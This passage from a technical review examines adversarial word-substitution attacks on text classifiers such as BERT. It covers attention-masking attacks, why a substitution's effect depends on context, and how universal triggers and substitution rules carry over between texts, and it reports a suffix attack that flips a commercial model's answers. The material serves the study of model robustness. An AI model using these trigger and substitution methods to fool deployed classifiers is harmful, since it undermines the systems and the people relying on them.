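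Even a perfect ranking of words by importance would not show which ones are weak. A good classifier should rely on "enjoyed", and the word is weak only if some replacement keeps the true label but flips the prediction. The attention weights for the original sentence do not measure whether such a replacement exists.

### Attention in larger models

Recent work on large language models mostly uses attention to trace which parts of a prompt led to an answer. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding malicious or false text in a long prompt, treats the average weight over all heads and layers as a baseline to improve on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to learn how much each head should count. The method removes parts of the prompt, records how the output changes, and finds the combination of the heads' attention weights that best predicts those changes. It worked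 about as well as earlier methods that need much more computation.

So the attention weights contain information about what an output depends on. But extracting it required testing directly what happens when text is removed. A plain average over one layer, like the one Hsieh and colleagues used, is not calibrated against such tests.

An attacker could get quite different "weak words" from the same model depending on how attention is summarised. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can help explain closed ones, compared several summaries. A word's average and maximum attention were fairly closely related, with r² between 0.67 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, was almost unrelated to either, with r² no higher than 0.054.

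The same study found that different models had similar attention patterns even when removing the same text affected them differently. This makes it hard to identify one model's faults from its attention patterns, because a pattern that two models share cannot explain why only one of them fails.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) is a close parallel to "jammed". It examined what happens when a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average attention to the forbidden word was nearly the same when the model used it anyway (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way.

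Gradients do not always reflect a model's behaviour more faithfully than attention does. In tests of faithfulness, *ICE* (2026) reports 73.4% for gradients and 59.6% for attention with the model LFM2 in French, but 80.4% for gradients and 82.7% for attention with Qwen in German. A method that works for one model may therefore need to be tested again on another.

These studies are indirect evidence here, since they measure how existing text affects an output and not which substitutions would flip a label.

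### Attacks on the attention pattern itself

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, attacked attention directly. Their program, HackAttend, leaves every word in place and switches off individual cells in BERT's attention tables. Each cell holds one weight. Switching off a cell before the softmax sets its weight to zero and spreads that weight's share over the remaining positions.

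HackAttend first ranks BERT's layers by how much the prediction worsens when it switches off all the heads in a layer, and then ranks the heads in the same way. Starting with the most sensitive head, it switches off the 1% of cells with the largest gradients and checks whether the answer becomes wrong. If not, it moves on to the next head. A table for 15 positions has 225 cells, so 1% is two cells.

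Liong and colleagues summarise the result as a 98% success rate from changing 1% of the attention. The rate depends heavily on the task:

| Task | BERT's accuracy before the attack | Success with random cells | Success with HackAttend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 64.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% |
| HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) | 39.6% | 88.4% | 99.9% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 51.8% | 77.9% | 100% |
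| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.9% | 0.6% | 27.4% |

The three near-perfect results come from multiple-choice tests on which BERT does poorly. On HellaSwag, BERT scores 39.6%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its margins there are probably small, and switching off random cells is enough to make 88% of its correct answers wrong. HackAttend usually fails on sentiment, where BERT is accurate. Much of the evidence on word substitution also comes from sentiment tasks. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on local keywords and less on attention.

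HackAttend can show that a prediction depends on particular connections inside BERT, but not that a word is weak, because it doesn't change any words. Someone who can only submit text can't mask an attention cell. They can replace a word, but that changes queries, keys and values together, so there may be no substitution that has the same effect as the mask.

One example shows how hard it is to explain a changed prediction from the two words that a blocked attention cell connects. BERT correctly labelled "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" as negative, but labelled it positive after HackAttend blocked the connection between "a" and "emotional" in one head. Liong and colleagues attribute the change to attention moving from "emotional" to "inconsistent", which they consider less informative. But "inconsistent" is the criticism in this sentence, so more attention to it should, if anything,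 have made the prediction more negative.

Picking the cells with large attention weights is also an inefficient way to find the fragile ones. On ReClor, HackAttend needed an average of 7.3 queries when it chose cells by gradient and 22.8 when it chose them by attention.

Tests of defences provide further evidence that fragile cells and weak words are different. Liong and colleagues tested two existing methods that make a model more robust by disturbing word vectors during training. On ReClor, one method raised BERT's accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler from 0.8% to 46.6%, and the other raised it to 50.2%. HackAttend still turned every correct answer into a wrong one. If the same fragile connections caused both kinds of error, training that protected against one should have protected at least partly against the other.

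Wu and colleagues used masks to train BERT rather than attack it, in a method called Adversarial Self-Attention. A second component learns which cells to switch off to disturb BERT's predictions most, with a penalty for each cell, while BERT learns to keep its predictions steady. The component produces a new mask for every text because Wu and colleagues assume that the vulnerable cells differ from one input to another.

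They did not test that assumption directly, but one comparison gives it some support. On PAWS-QQP, a set of deliberately misleading question pairs, ordinary BERT reached 81.7% accuracy. Training with randomly placed masks, in the same proportions the component had learned, raised this to 85.4%, and training with the learned masks raised it to 87.7%. The placement of the masks therefore seems to matter, though the 2.3-point difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. Masking the cells with the highest attention weights gave 84.6%, the lowest accuracy of any masking method they tried.

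If the assumption is right, a list of fragile cells would be valid only for the text that produced it. HackAttend and Adversarial Self-Attention also disagree about where such cells tend to be. HackAttend succeeded most often in BERT's top layer on every task except sentiment, and Liong and colleagues say this is because the top layer handles long-range connections. The masks in Adversarial Self-Attention fell mostly in the bottom layers. Wu and colleagues say this is because the vectors have become too similar by the top for attention to matter much. Both explanations sound reasonable, but they can't both explain where BERT's attention is weak in general.

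## Why the effect of a changed word depends on the rest of the text

Wu and colleagues assumed that the fragile attention cells differ from text to text. The way self-attention is computed gives a reason to expect that the fragile words do too. In the same model, replacing one word with another may flip the label of one review, while the same replacement leaves another review's label unchanged.

### What one substitution changes in an attention layer

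When a substitution replaces the word at position j, the first layer computes a new query, key and value from the new word's vector. Each changes a different part of the calculation. The attention scores form a table in which row i holds the scores from position i.

The new key changes one score in every other row, by an amount that depends on the query of that row's word. The new query changes every score in row j, because each is computed from it. The new value does not change the scores, but it changes what each position receives from position j.

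The softmax then passes each change along the row. For any two positions j and k, a small change in the score s_ik changes the weight a_ij at the rate

∂a_ij / ∂s_ik = a_ij (1[j = k] − a_ik)

Here 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. As a word's score rises, its weight a rises at the rate a(1 − a), and all the other weights in the row fall.

The weights in the earlier three-word text were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third word's score rises slightly, its weight grows at a rate of 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082 per unit of score, while the first weight falls at 0.060 and the second at 0.022. If the third word had started with half of the attention, its weight would have grown at a rate of 0.25, about three times as fast. The effect of the same change in a word's score therefore depends on the scores of the other words.

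These rates hold for small changes, and a substitution can be a large one. An exact formula is still possible for every row except j. Only one score changes in such a row, so the softmax rescales all the other weights by the same factor. Let m be the average of the other words' value vectors, weighted by their attention. This average stays the same. If the weight on position j goes from a to a', and its value from v to v', the output changes by

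a'(v' − m) − a(v − m)

Only v and v' come from the two exchanged words alone. The weights a and a' depend on the scores of all the words in the row, and m comes entirely from the context.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive a similar split for very small changes to any of the vectors. Their derivative has one term for the keys, one for the values and one for the query. In the key and query terms, a word's contribution depends on how far its vector is from the weighted average of the text's vectors, so a word close to that average can gain or lose attention with little effect on the output.

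### The same substitution in two texts

Whether a changed word flips the label can depend on the rest of the text, as an invented example shows. Suppose the margin depends on a single row of attention, and each word contributes a fixed amount u multiplied by its attention weight. Call the exponential of a word's score its strength. The word's weight is then its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths.

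Text A has three words with strengths 2, 1 and 1. Their contributions are +1, 0 and 0, so the margin is 2/4 = 0.50. Text B is the same except that its first word has strength 6, so its margin is 6/8 = 0.75. In both texts, a substitution replaces the third word with one of strength 3 and contribution −1.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths before | 2, 1, 1 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Margin before | 0.50 | 0.75 |
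| Strengths after | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 1, 3 |
| Weight of the new word | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Margin after | −0.17 | 0.30 |

The label flips in text A but not in text B. Text B starts with a larger margin, and its margin falls by less, 0.45 instead of 0.67. Either difference alone would have kept the label from flipping. A fall of 0.67 would have left text B with a margin of 0.08, and a fall of 0.45 would have left text A with a margin of 0.05.

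The model gives the new word the same score and the same value in both texts, so the difference in its effect comes from the first word. An attack on text A would put the third word on the list of weak words, even though it never changes the first.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on the context. Suppose a substitution replaces a word of strength 1 and contribution +0.6 with one of strength 4 and contribution +0.5. The new word is slightly weaker praise but draws more attention. The other words have a total strength of 2. If they contribute −0.2 on average, the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.27, because the new word takes attention away from criticism. If they contribute +1 on average, the margin falls from 0.87 to 0.67, because the new word takes attention away from stronger praise.

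### How later layers pass the change on

In BERT's first layer, replacing one word does not change the attention score between two others. When "jammed" replaces "enjoyed" in "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the score from "visit" to "here" stays the same, although the attention weight may change because the softmax computes it from the scores for all the words.

This is no longer true in the second layer. The vectors at "visit" and "here" now both contain something taken from "jammed", so the query at "visit" has changed by some Δq and the key at "here" by some Δk. Before the division by √d, their new score is

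(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk

A substitution can therefore alter how two unchanged words attend to each other. The last term is a product of two changes, and both depend on the attention weights in the layer below. Such products are also one reason the effect of making two substitutions together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for proving that no change below a certain size can flip a label. Earlier verification methods, built for simpler networks, could not handle self-attention, because it multiplies together quantities that have both changed and because the output at each position depends on the input at every position. The new method bounds the effect of a change on the output, but it computes the safe size separately for each text and each choice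 of positions to change.

### The argument that a change stays contained

This shows that the context can matter, but not that it matters much. If a substitution hardly changed the attention scores, its effect would be easier to predict. Hsieh and colleagues give a theorem suggesting that the change may be small. They wanted to explain why BERT was harder to fool than the LSTM, even though changing one word can in principle affect every attention score.

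Suppose changing a word moves its vector by Δ, whose length is at most δ. The attention score from any other position i to the changed word then changes by the dot product of x_i and a vector w, which is computed from Δ and the learned query and key matrices and is the same for every i. The length of w is at most Cδ, where C is the product of the largest factors by which the two matrices can stretch a vector.

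The theorem assumes that the vectors x_i lie uniformly on a sphere of radius one in d dimensions. When d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so most of the dot products are small. More exactly, the square of x_i · w averages |w|²/d, and the expected change in the score is therefore at most

Cδ / √d

For BERT's 768-number vectors, √d is about 27.7. If C and δ were both 1, a score would move by at most 0.036 on average, changing the word's strength by less than 4%. The change could be larger at a few positions whose vectors align with w. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the disturbance is sparse.

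Even if all the theorem's assumptions held, a word's effect could still differ between texts. The theorem covers the scores from other positions towards the changed word, but not the scores in the word's own row, which all change, or the word's value. Even if no weight changed, the output would still change by a(v' − v), and the weight a differs between texts. In the example above, the third word starts with a weight of 0.25 in text A and 0.125 in text B. The theorem also averages over random contexts, so the few positions with a large change will differ between texts.

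### Whether the theorem's assumptions hold

The theorem concerns small changes, but replacing a word replaces its whole vector. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) bounds how far a text's initial vectors can move when k tokens (words or pieces of words) change. The limit is √2 · ‖W‖ · √k, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the embedding table can stretch a vector. This limit is the same for a close synonym and an unrelated word, so it doesn't guarantee that a substitution changes the vectors only slightly.

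Replacing a word with a similar one makes the shift in its vector smaller, but the shift can still be large. Similarity between vectors usually means the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are still 0.63 apart. When Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced words in film reviews with their nearest neighbours in BERT's vocabulary, in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, rarer words produced larger shifts.

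A δ of 0.63 would do little harm if C were close to 1, but C is probably much larger. Castin and colleagues estimate that a related quantity, which combines the query and key matrices with the typical length of BERT's and GPT-2's vectors on real text, is between 100 and 1,000. After the vectors are rescaled to length one, C must be at least as large as this quantity. If C is 100 and δ is 0.63, the theorem allows an average change in score of about 2.3, which multiplies a word's strength by ten. The real change may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer guarantees that.

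The second assumption, that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, often fails. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes how the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have similar vectors. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports that the average cosine similarity between words in a model's vocabulary was 0.76 for one text-embedding model and 0.73 for another. An even spread would give about 0.

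Vectors of length one with an average similarity of 0.75 share a common component with a length of about 0.87. If w points along that component, the scores towards the changed word all move together by about 0.87 times the length of w, compared with the theorem's average of 0.036 times that length, so the change is neither small nor sparse. If w is perpendicular to the common component, the scores move less than the theorem's average. A cone can therefore make the scores move more or less than that average, depending on the direction of w.

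It is unclear how badly this assumption fails in the first layer. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises evidence that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, and that the cone arises mostly because that centre is shifted away from zero. The problem also seems to originate in the vectors a model uses to produce words rather than in those that represent its input, which would make the assumption more reasonable for the input to the first layer.

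The amount of crowding varies widely between models, however. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and finds the crowding about 60 times stronger in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most affected one. *Shrink the longest* (2025) finds that crowding also tends to increase in higher layers, so a result that holds for the first layer may not hold for those above it.

The most serious problem is that the theorem covers only one layer. Hsieh and colleagues plotted how far each position's vector in BERT moved after a one-word change. The disturbance was sparse after the first layer, as they had predicted, but then spread gradually to the whole sequence. BERT makes its prediction from the last layer, where the theorem does not apply.

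Conti and colleagues measured this spread more systematically in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. For each of 500 reviews, they found the five words whose replacement by a nearest neighbour altered the initial vectors least, and followed each change through all 12 layers. The average distance between the original and modified texts grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell. They attribute this drop to training, which adapts the last layer to the classification task.

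Substitutions that began with similarly small shifts also had increasingly different effects at greater depth, as one would expect if the context shapes how a change spreads through the model. But the evidence is indirect. The replaced words were often commas, full stops and numbers, and different reviews had different words replaced. Conti and colleagues did not run the cleaner test of making the same substitution in many reviews, and they measured distances between vectors instead of margins.

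They also traced the word "ashamed" through one review. Up to the ninth layer, the vector at its position stayed closer to "ashamed" than to any other vocabulary word. By the last layer, its nearest neighbours were the marker that ends a text and unrelated entries such as "2005" and "courses". The vectors that BERT uses to classify a text are therefore hard to connect with individual words.

Larger language models show a partly similar pattern. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a small disturbance to one token's vector grows quickly in the first few layers, levels off in the middle and shrinks in the last ones. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance is almost exactly proportional to its initial size. This suggests that small disturbances behave predictably around a given text, but does not show that the same proportion holds for other texts.

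The total disturbance is also large. Hsieh and colleagues measured an average shift of 56% in BERT's vectors and 83% in the LSTM's, which supports their claim that a changed word disturbs BERT less. But a vector that shifts by 56% without changing length has turned by about 33 degrees.

### Limits on the sensitivity of attention

The theorem describes an average case, while other research examines how sensitive attention can be in the worst case. This is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If self-attention had a small Lipschitz constant that held for all inputs, it would limit the effect of any substitution in any text.

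No such constant exists for standard self-attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the ratio can become arbitrarily large. Their proof is easiest to follow when each word's vector is a single number x_i and the score between two words is the product of their numbers. If x_i is 0, all the scores from position i are 0, and its output is the plain average of the numbers. Nudging x_i away from 0 moves the output at a rate of

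variance of all the numbers + 1/n

where n is the number of words. Suppose the text is 0, 1, −1. The variance is 2/3, so the output at the first position moves at a rate of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. For the text 0, 10, −10 the variance is 66.7 and the rate is 67. The same nudge to the same word has 67 times the effect, only because the other two words lie further apart.

Each attention score multiplies two word vectors, so long vectors turn a small change in one word into a large change in its scores. The softmax does not cause this sensitivity by itself. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the softmax's output never changes by more than half the change in the scores.

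A trained model such as BERT has a finite limit on its sensitivity, despite Kim and colleagues' result. Their proof needs vectors of unlimited length, and BERT rescales its vectors between layers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a model has a finite number of possible inputs, which are therefore bounded. But a limit that covers the worst possible text can be much too high for an ordinary one, so later researchers have looked for local bounds, which apply near a given input.

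Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set three such bounds side by side, and each contains some measurement of the input. Two contain the length of the text and a limit on the size of its vectors. The third, by Yudin and colleagues, also uses the attention weights. For one attention head, the sensitivity is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ · max_i ‖M_i‖)

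The double bars again mean the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The value matrix W_V and the matrix A, which combines the query and key matrices, are part of the model and are the same for every text. The word vectors X, the attention weights P, and the softmax derivatives M_i for row i change with the text.

The last factor, ‖M_i‖, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two words share all the attention equally. It falls to 0.18 when the split is 0.9 to 0.1, and to 0.02 when it is 0.99 to 0.01. It is also small when attention spreads evenly over many words, at 0.01 for a hundred words. Attention is therefore most easily disturbed when a position divides it about equally between two words, and whether that happens depends on the text.

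Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on vision models. They trained one to avoid these intermediate patterns, and its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 images rose from 27.5% to 32.6% for one type of attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. This suggests that the attention pattern affects robustness in practice, though images, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

An upper bound can vary with the text even if the actual sensitivity does not. Castin and colleagues measured the sensitivity directly, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT's attention layers, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long was about twice as sensitive. For inputs they had built to be fragile, it grew with the square root, so an input 16 times as long would be four times as sensitive. Their measure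 adds up the changes at all positions, so this growth does not mean that a model's classification of a long review is easier to change.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which attention patterns are most sensitive. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) lets every score in a row change by up to a fixed amount and adds up the absolute changes in the weights. By this measure, attention is most sensitive whenever some group of words holds exactly half of it. Attention spread evenly over an even number of words meets this condition, but it is among the least sensitive patterns in Yudin and colleagues' analysis.

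For a single substitution, the difference between the two measures depends on the layer. In the first layer, most rows have only one changed score. If a hundred words share the attention equally, a small increase in one score changes the weights by a total of only about 0.02 per unit of score. In later layers, every score in a row can change at once, and many small changes in the weights can add up, as in Emadi's measure.

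Emadi also followed three language models with 774 million parameters through early training. On average, the largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174, so attention became much more concentrated. But in every layer he sampled, at least half of the rows stayed close to the maximum sensitivity, while a minority became much less sensitive because one word received most of the attention. Rows in the same layer can therefore differ greatly in how sensitive they are to a change in their scores. The models were not classifiers, so the result does not show how easily a substitution would flip a label.

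## Whether a fooling change works in other texts

Self-attention allows one substitution to flip the label of one text and leave another unchanged, as in the invented texts A and B. How often real substitutions behave this way is an empirical question. The carry-over rate answers it for a single substitution:

carry-over rate = suitable texts whose label flips / all other suitable texts

A text is suitable if it contains the original word, the model labels it correctly before the change, and that label should still be correct afterwards. If replacing "film" with "films" changed the model's label for 3 of 200 suitable reviews, the carry-over rate would be 1.5%.

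Chiang and Lee found that PWWS often picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so the same swap can be fair in one text and bad in another. Anyone who measures how often a swap also fools the model in other texts has to decide whether to count texts that use the word in another sense, and that choice affects the rate.

Carry-over is different from transfer, which means that the same attacked text also fools other models. An attack may transfer without carrying over if two models mislabel one odd sentence but the same change fools neither of them in other texts. It may also carry over without transferring if only one model mishandles a word, but does so in every text.

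### Why the first text is a biased guide

An attack program keeps the substitution that works best in the text it is attacking, so the substitution's effect there tends to be larger than its effect in general. The difference can be measured by splitting the fall in margin into a general part, which is the substitution's average effect over all suitable texts, and a local part, which comes from the other words in this text.

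Suppose the program tries 50 substitutions. Their general parts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, and their local parts with a standard deviation of 0.20, independently and along a normal curve. (These numbers are invented.) The sum of the two parts has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the largest of 50 such sums averages about 2.25 standard deviations. The winning substitution therefore lowers the margin by about 0.50. On average, the general part makes up

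0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2

of that fall, so the same substitution lowers the margin by only about 0.10 in other texts. The fall of 0.50 is real, but it is a poor prediction for the next text.

Attacks succeed most easily on texts where the model's margin was already small. Other texts will usually have a larger margin, so the same change is less likely to fool the model there.

Searching over several texts at once removes much of the bias. If the program picks the substitution with the largest average effect over ten texts, the local parts of the effect mostly cancel out, and the general part makes up about 71% of the fall in the margin. This substitution lowers the margin by about 0.27 on the ten texts and 0.19 on new ones. The fall on new texts is almost twice as large as with a substitution picked using a single text.

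### Replacement rules

Ribeiro and colleagues derived rules from single-text attacks, which shows that some of these attacks generalise. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools a model, their program proposes several rules that would produce this change, such as replacing "What" with "Which" everywhere, or only before a noun. It rejects the first because that rule would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". It then looks for a set of rules that flip the model's predictions on many different texts.

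The rules Ribeiro and colleagues list for movie reviews each flipped between 1% and 4% of the classifier's correct answers. Each rule must have flipped a larger share of the texts it could apply to, because these percentages count all correctly labelled texts, including those it couldn't apply to. For example, if a rule applied only to sentences containing "movie", and a fifth of the sentences did, flipping 2% of all sentences would mean flipping 10% of the suitable ones. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose the rules partly because they flipped many texts in the same data, so the percentages may be somewhat inflated.

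Even a good set of rules fools the model on fewer texts than attacks tailored to each text. When people picked the best of five machine-made paraphrases for each movie-review sentence, they found a valid attack on about a third of the sentences. The rules that experts accepted, at most ten per expert, together flipped the model's prediction on 10.9%.

These rates come from fastText, which has no self-attention. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested word-replacement rules on BERT. They made every permitted synonym substitution in the training texts, one at a time, and recorded how far each moved the scores of six models towards a wrong label. They averaged these changes over all the texts with the same correct label to estimate the part of each substitution's effect that doesn't depend on the particular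 text. One rule for positive movie reviews replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", and one for negative reviews replaces "excellent" with "splendid".

The attack applied the highest-scoring rules that fitted each new text, changing up to 30% of its words, without querying the target model. The table compares it with two attacks that run a separate search for each text. AG News is a collection of news articles in four topic classes.

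| Attack on BERT | Queries per text | Success on AG News | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 33.0% | 58.3% |
| PWWS | 178 on AG News, 98 on MR | 33.2% | 78.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 498 on AG News, 167 on MR | 65.5% | 92.8% |

Many substitutions evidently have some general effect on BERT, since rules fixed in advance did as well as PWWS on news. But a more thorough search of each text succeeded far more often, and some of its extra successes probably depend on the surrounding text. The success rates are also for whole attacks that change several words, so they don't show how often any one rule works in other texts. Some rules also use doubtful synonyms. For example, replacing "average" with "mediocre" in a positive review adds a criticism.

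Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, came closer to measuring how well individual words' effects carry over to other texts. For each word in BERT's vocabulary, they estimated the share of correctly labelled sentences whose label flips when that word replaces some other word. This share, which they call the word's single-word flip capability, is at least 6.5% for 95% of words. The word "online", for example, repeatedly changed the label from business news to technology news.

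Fifty words with high flip capability were enough to fool BERT on 93.5% of MR sentences, with one word changed in each. TextFooler, which can change several words, fooled BERT on 72.4% in the same comparison.

Flip capability usually overestimates the carry-over rate. It lets the new word go wherever it is most likely to change the model's prediction, so "online" might replace "profits" in one article and "yesterday" in another. The measure also ignores meaning, so "dreadful" could score highly in movie reviews just because it makes many of them negative. Xu and colleagues filtered their actual attacks for similarity and fluency, but such filters often miss changes in meaning.

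### Triggers that work on almost any text

A trigger is a short string of words that an attacker adds to a text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers that work on a whole class of texts in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their program starts with a filler such as "the the the". It uses gradients averaged over a batch of texts to find the replacement words that should most increase the wrong label's score, then repeats this with new batches. They then tested the triggers on texts that the search had not used.

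Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SNLI, putting the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%, and "championship" reduced it to 0.8%. Pairs labeled contradiction were much harder to flip, and the most effective word, "joyously", only lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 73.3%.

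Some of these flips may be correct. "Nobody" is a negation, and adding anything to a hypothesis can stop it from following from the premise. Adding a word rarely removes a contradiction, which may be one reason the contradiction pairs held up better. Wallace and colleagues suggest another reason. The models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap.

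*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) gives evidence that changes of meaning matter. The strongest trigger against a fact-checking model reduced its F1 score to 0.014 on claims that the evidence supports, but it also reversed the claims' meaning. When the search also had to keep each claim close to its original meaning, the drop in F1 was 0.642 smaller.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, built triggers for BERT from its attention connections. To score each connection, they scaled a layer's attention weights from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, measured at each step how sensitive the prediction was to each weight, and multiplied the average sensitivity by the weight. A connection scores highly only if it carries attention and the prediction responds to it.

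In one MultiNLI pair that BERT labelled a contradiction, the strongest connections linked "floods" with "ice" and "Iowa" with "Florida". Hao and colleagues inserted these four words into other pairs at the same relative positions, and BERT began to label those as contradictions too. They collected candidate triggers from 3,000 texts in this way. The last column below shows the minimum share of BERT's correct answers that the best trigger must have flipped, given the fall in accuracy.

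| Task and correct label | Accuracy before | Accuracy with best trigger | Correct answers flipped, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, entailment | 82.87% | 0.80% | 99% |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | 84.94% | 34.17% | 60% |
| MultiNLI, neutral | 82.00% | 34.77% | 58% |
| SST-2, positive | 92.79% | 54.95% | 41% |
| SST-2, negative | 91.82% | 72.20% | 21% |

These are very high rates for a change that ignores the rest of the text, and they come from a self-attention model. But the top figure is hard to interpret because its trigger, "with" and "math" added to the second sentence of entailment pairs, may change the correct answer. If a premise doesn't mention math, a hypothesis that does arguably no longer follows. One of the weaker triggers for positive reviews, "offers" and "little", has a similar problem. Both words passed a filter meant to exclude sentiment words, but "offers little"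 is a criticism.

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and Xiao (*FlipJev*) attacked Jev, a commercial language model that answers fixed questions about a document, such as whether a news text is about sports. They added a short suffix, under a stricter rule that it could not contain any word naming the subject of the question. For each of ten text datasets, they searched for the suffix with the largest average effect on ten documents, then tried it on new documents.

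The suffixes flipped the answer for 43% of the new documents on average, ranging from 10% to 67% between datasets, while a neutral note of similar purpose flipped none. One suffix, found with a question about computer science, flipped the answer for 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets with different questions. The search always pushed the answer from "yes" towards "no", so this suffix may exploit a general tendency to answer "no" that has little to do with the topic. Either way, strong carry-over also occurs in models newer than BERT.

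### Word scores for a whole corpus

Rules and triggers use new words chosen in advance. Other attacks test whether the same original words are also vulnerable in different texts.

In *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021) trained a small neural network on part of a dataset and used it to give every word a single importance score. In each new text, they swapped two letters in the words with the highest scores, for example changing "movie" to "moive". They compared this with WordBug, which scores the words of each text separately.

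On IMDB reviews, WordBug lowered accuracy slightly more than the fixed scores did, by less than one percentage point. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the fixed scores lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than WordBug did. The targeted models included one with self-attention. These models treat a misspelled word as an unknown word, so the attack works much like deleting it. The result therefore suggests that models rely on many of the same words across a corpus, but not that a particular synonym would cause errors across it.

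In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) tested a way of choosing which words to replace with synonyms when attacking BERT. Their program keeps every text it has submitted in earlier attacks, successful or not. It fits a simple statistical model that gives each word a coefficient for how strongly it is associated with a successful attack. In the next text, it attacks the words with the highest coefficients first, instead of building a new word importance ranking.

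On IMDB, this reduced the queries per review from 1,134 to 430, and BERT's accuracy under attack fell slightly further, from 13.6% to 12.1%. But the share of changed words rose by about 40%, from 6.1% to 8.7%. Experience with other reviews is therefore a useful but imprecise guide for an attacker.

### Signs that effects are local

Even the triggers that carry over best depend on how their words are arranged and where they appear, as well as on the words themselves. Hao and colleagues found that their triggers were sensitive to the order of the inserted words and to their relative position in the text. Wallace and colleagues found that shuffling the words in triggers against question-answering models made them much weaker on average, although the best new order was nearly as good as the original.

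Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, examined how much a word's importance varies between sentences. They trained a program to hide as many words as possible from a self-attention model without changing its prediction. A word's score, from 0 to 1, reflects how likely the program is to leave it visible. They compared each common word's highest and lowest scores across SNLI sentences.

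The gaps were large for most words, reaching about 0.5 for a model that identifies paraphrases and coming closer to 1 for an entailment model. The same word can therefore be nearly irrelevant in one sentence and essential in another.

However, the method exaggerates the variation. Javorský and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every sentence has a word at 0 and a word at 1, which stretches small differences. The gap between the highest and lowest score also tends to grow with the number of sentences. The scores measure how much a prediction depends on a word, not what happens when a synonym replaces it.

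Changing the surrounding words can also undo an attack. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports that replacing random words with synonyms often restored the correct label for news articles that TextFooler had altered to fool a classifier. The replacements did little harm to accuracy on unaltered articles. This suggests that many of the attacks depended on the surrounding words. But some of the replaced words must have been ones that TextFooler had changed, and the classifier was a convolutional network without self-attention.

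Recent studies of larger language models mostly vary the instructions in the prompt and keep the texts the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words in the instructions with synonyms shifted a model's annotations by 3.23 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Restructuring the clauses shifted them by 8 to 28 points. The small average shift for synonyms doesn't rule out larger effects on individual texts, because flips in opposite directions would cancel out.

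*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two language models that judge answers, using two versions of the same instructions. The second version made the verdicts less consistent, mainly on questions that were already borderline under the first. This fits the point about small margins, but the test covered only ten questions.

*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in a language model's accuracy into differences between test items, differences between rewordings of the same item, and random variation between runs. This can show how much rewording matters overall. But the method treats each rewording as belonging to one item, so it doesn't separate rewordings that lower accuracy in every text from those that lower it only in certain texts. Telling them apart requires making the same change in many texts and comparing the results. Few such tests exist for single-synonym changes in large models.

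### Whether attacks transfer to other models

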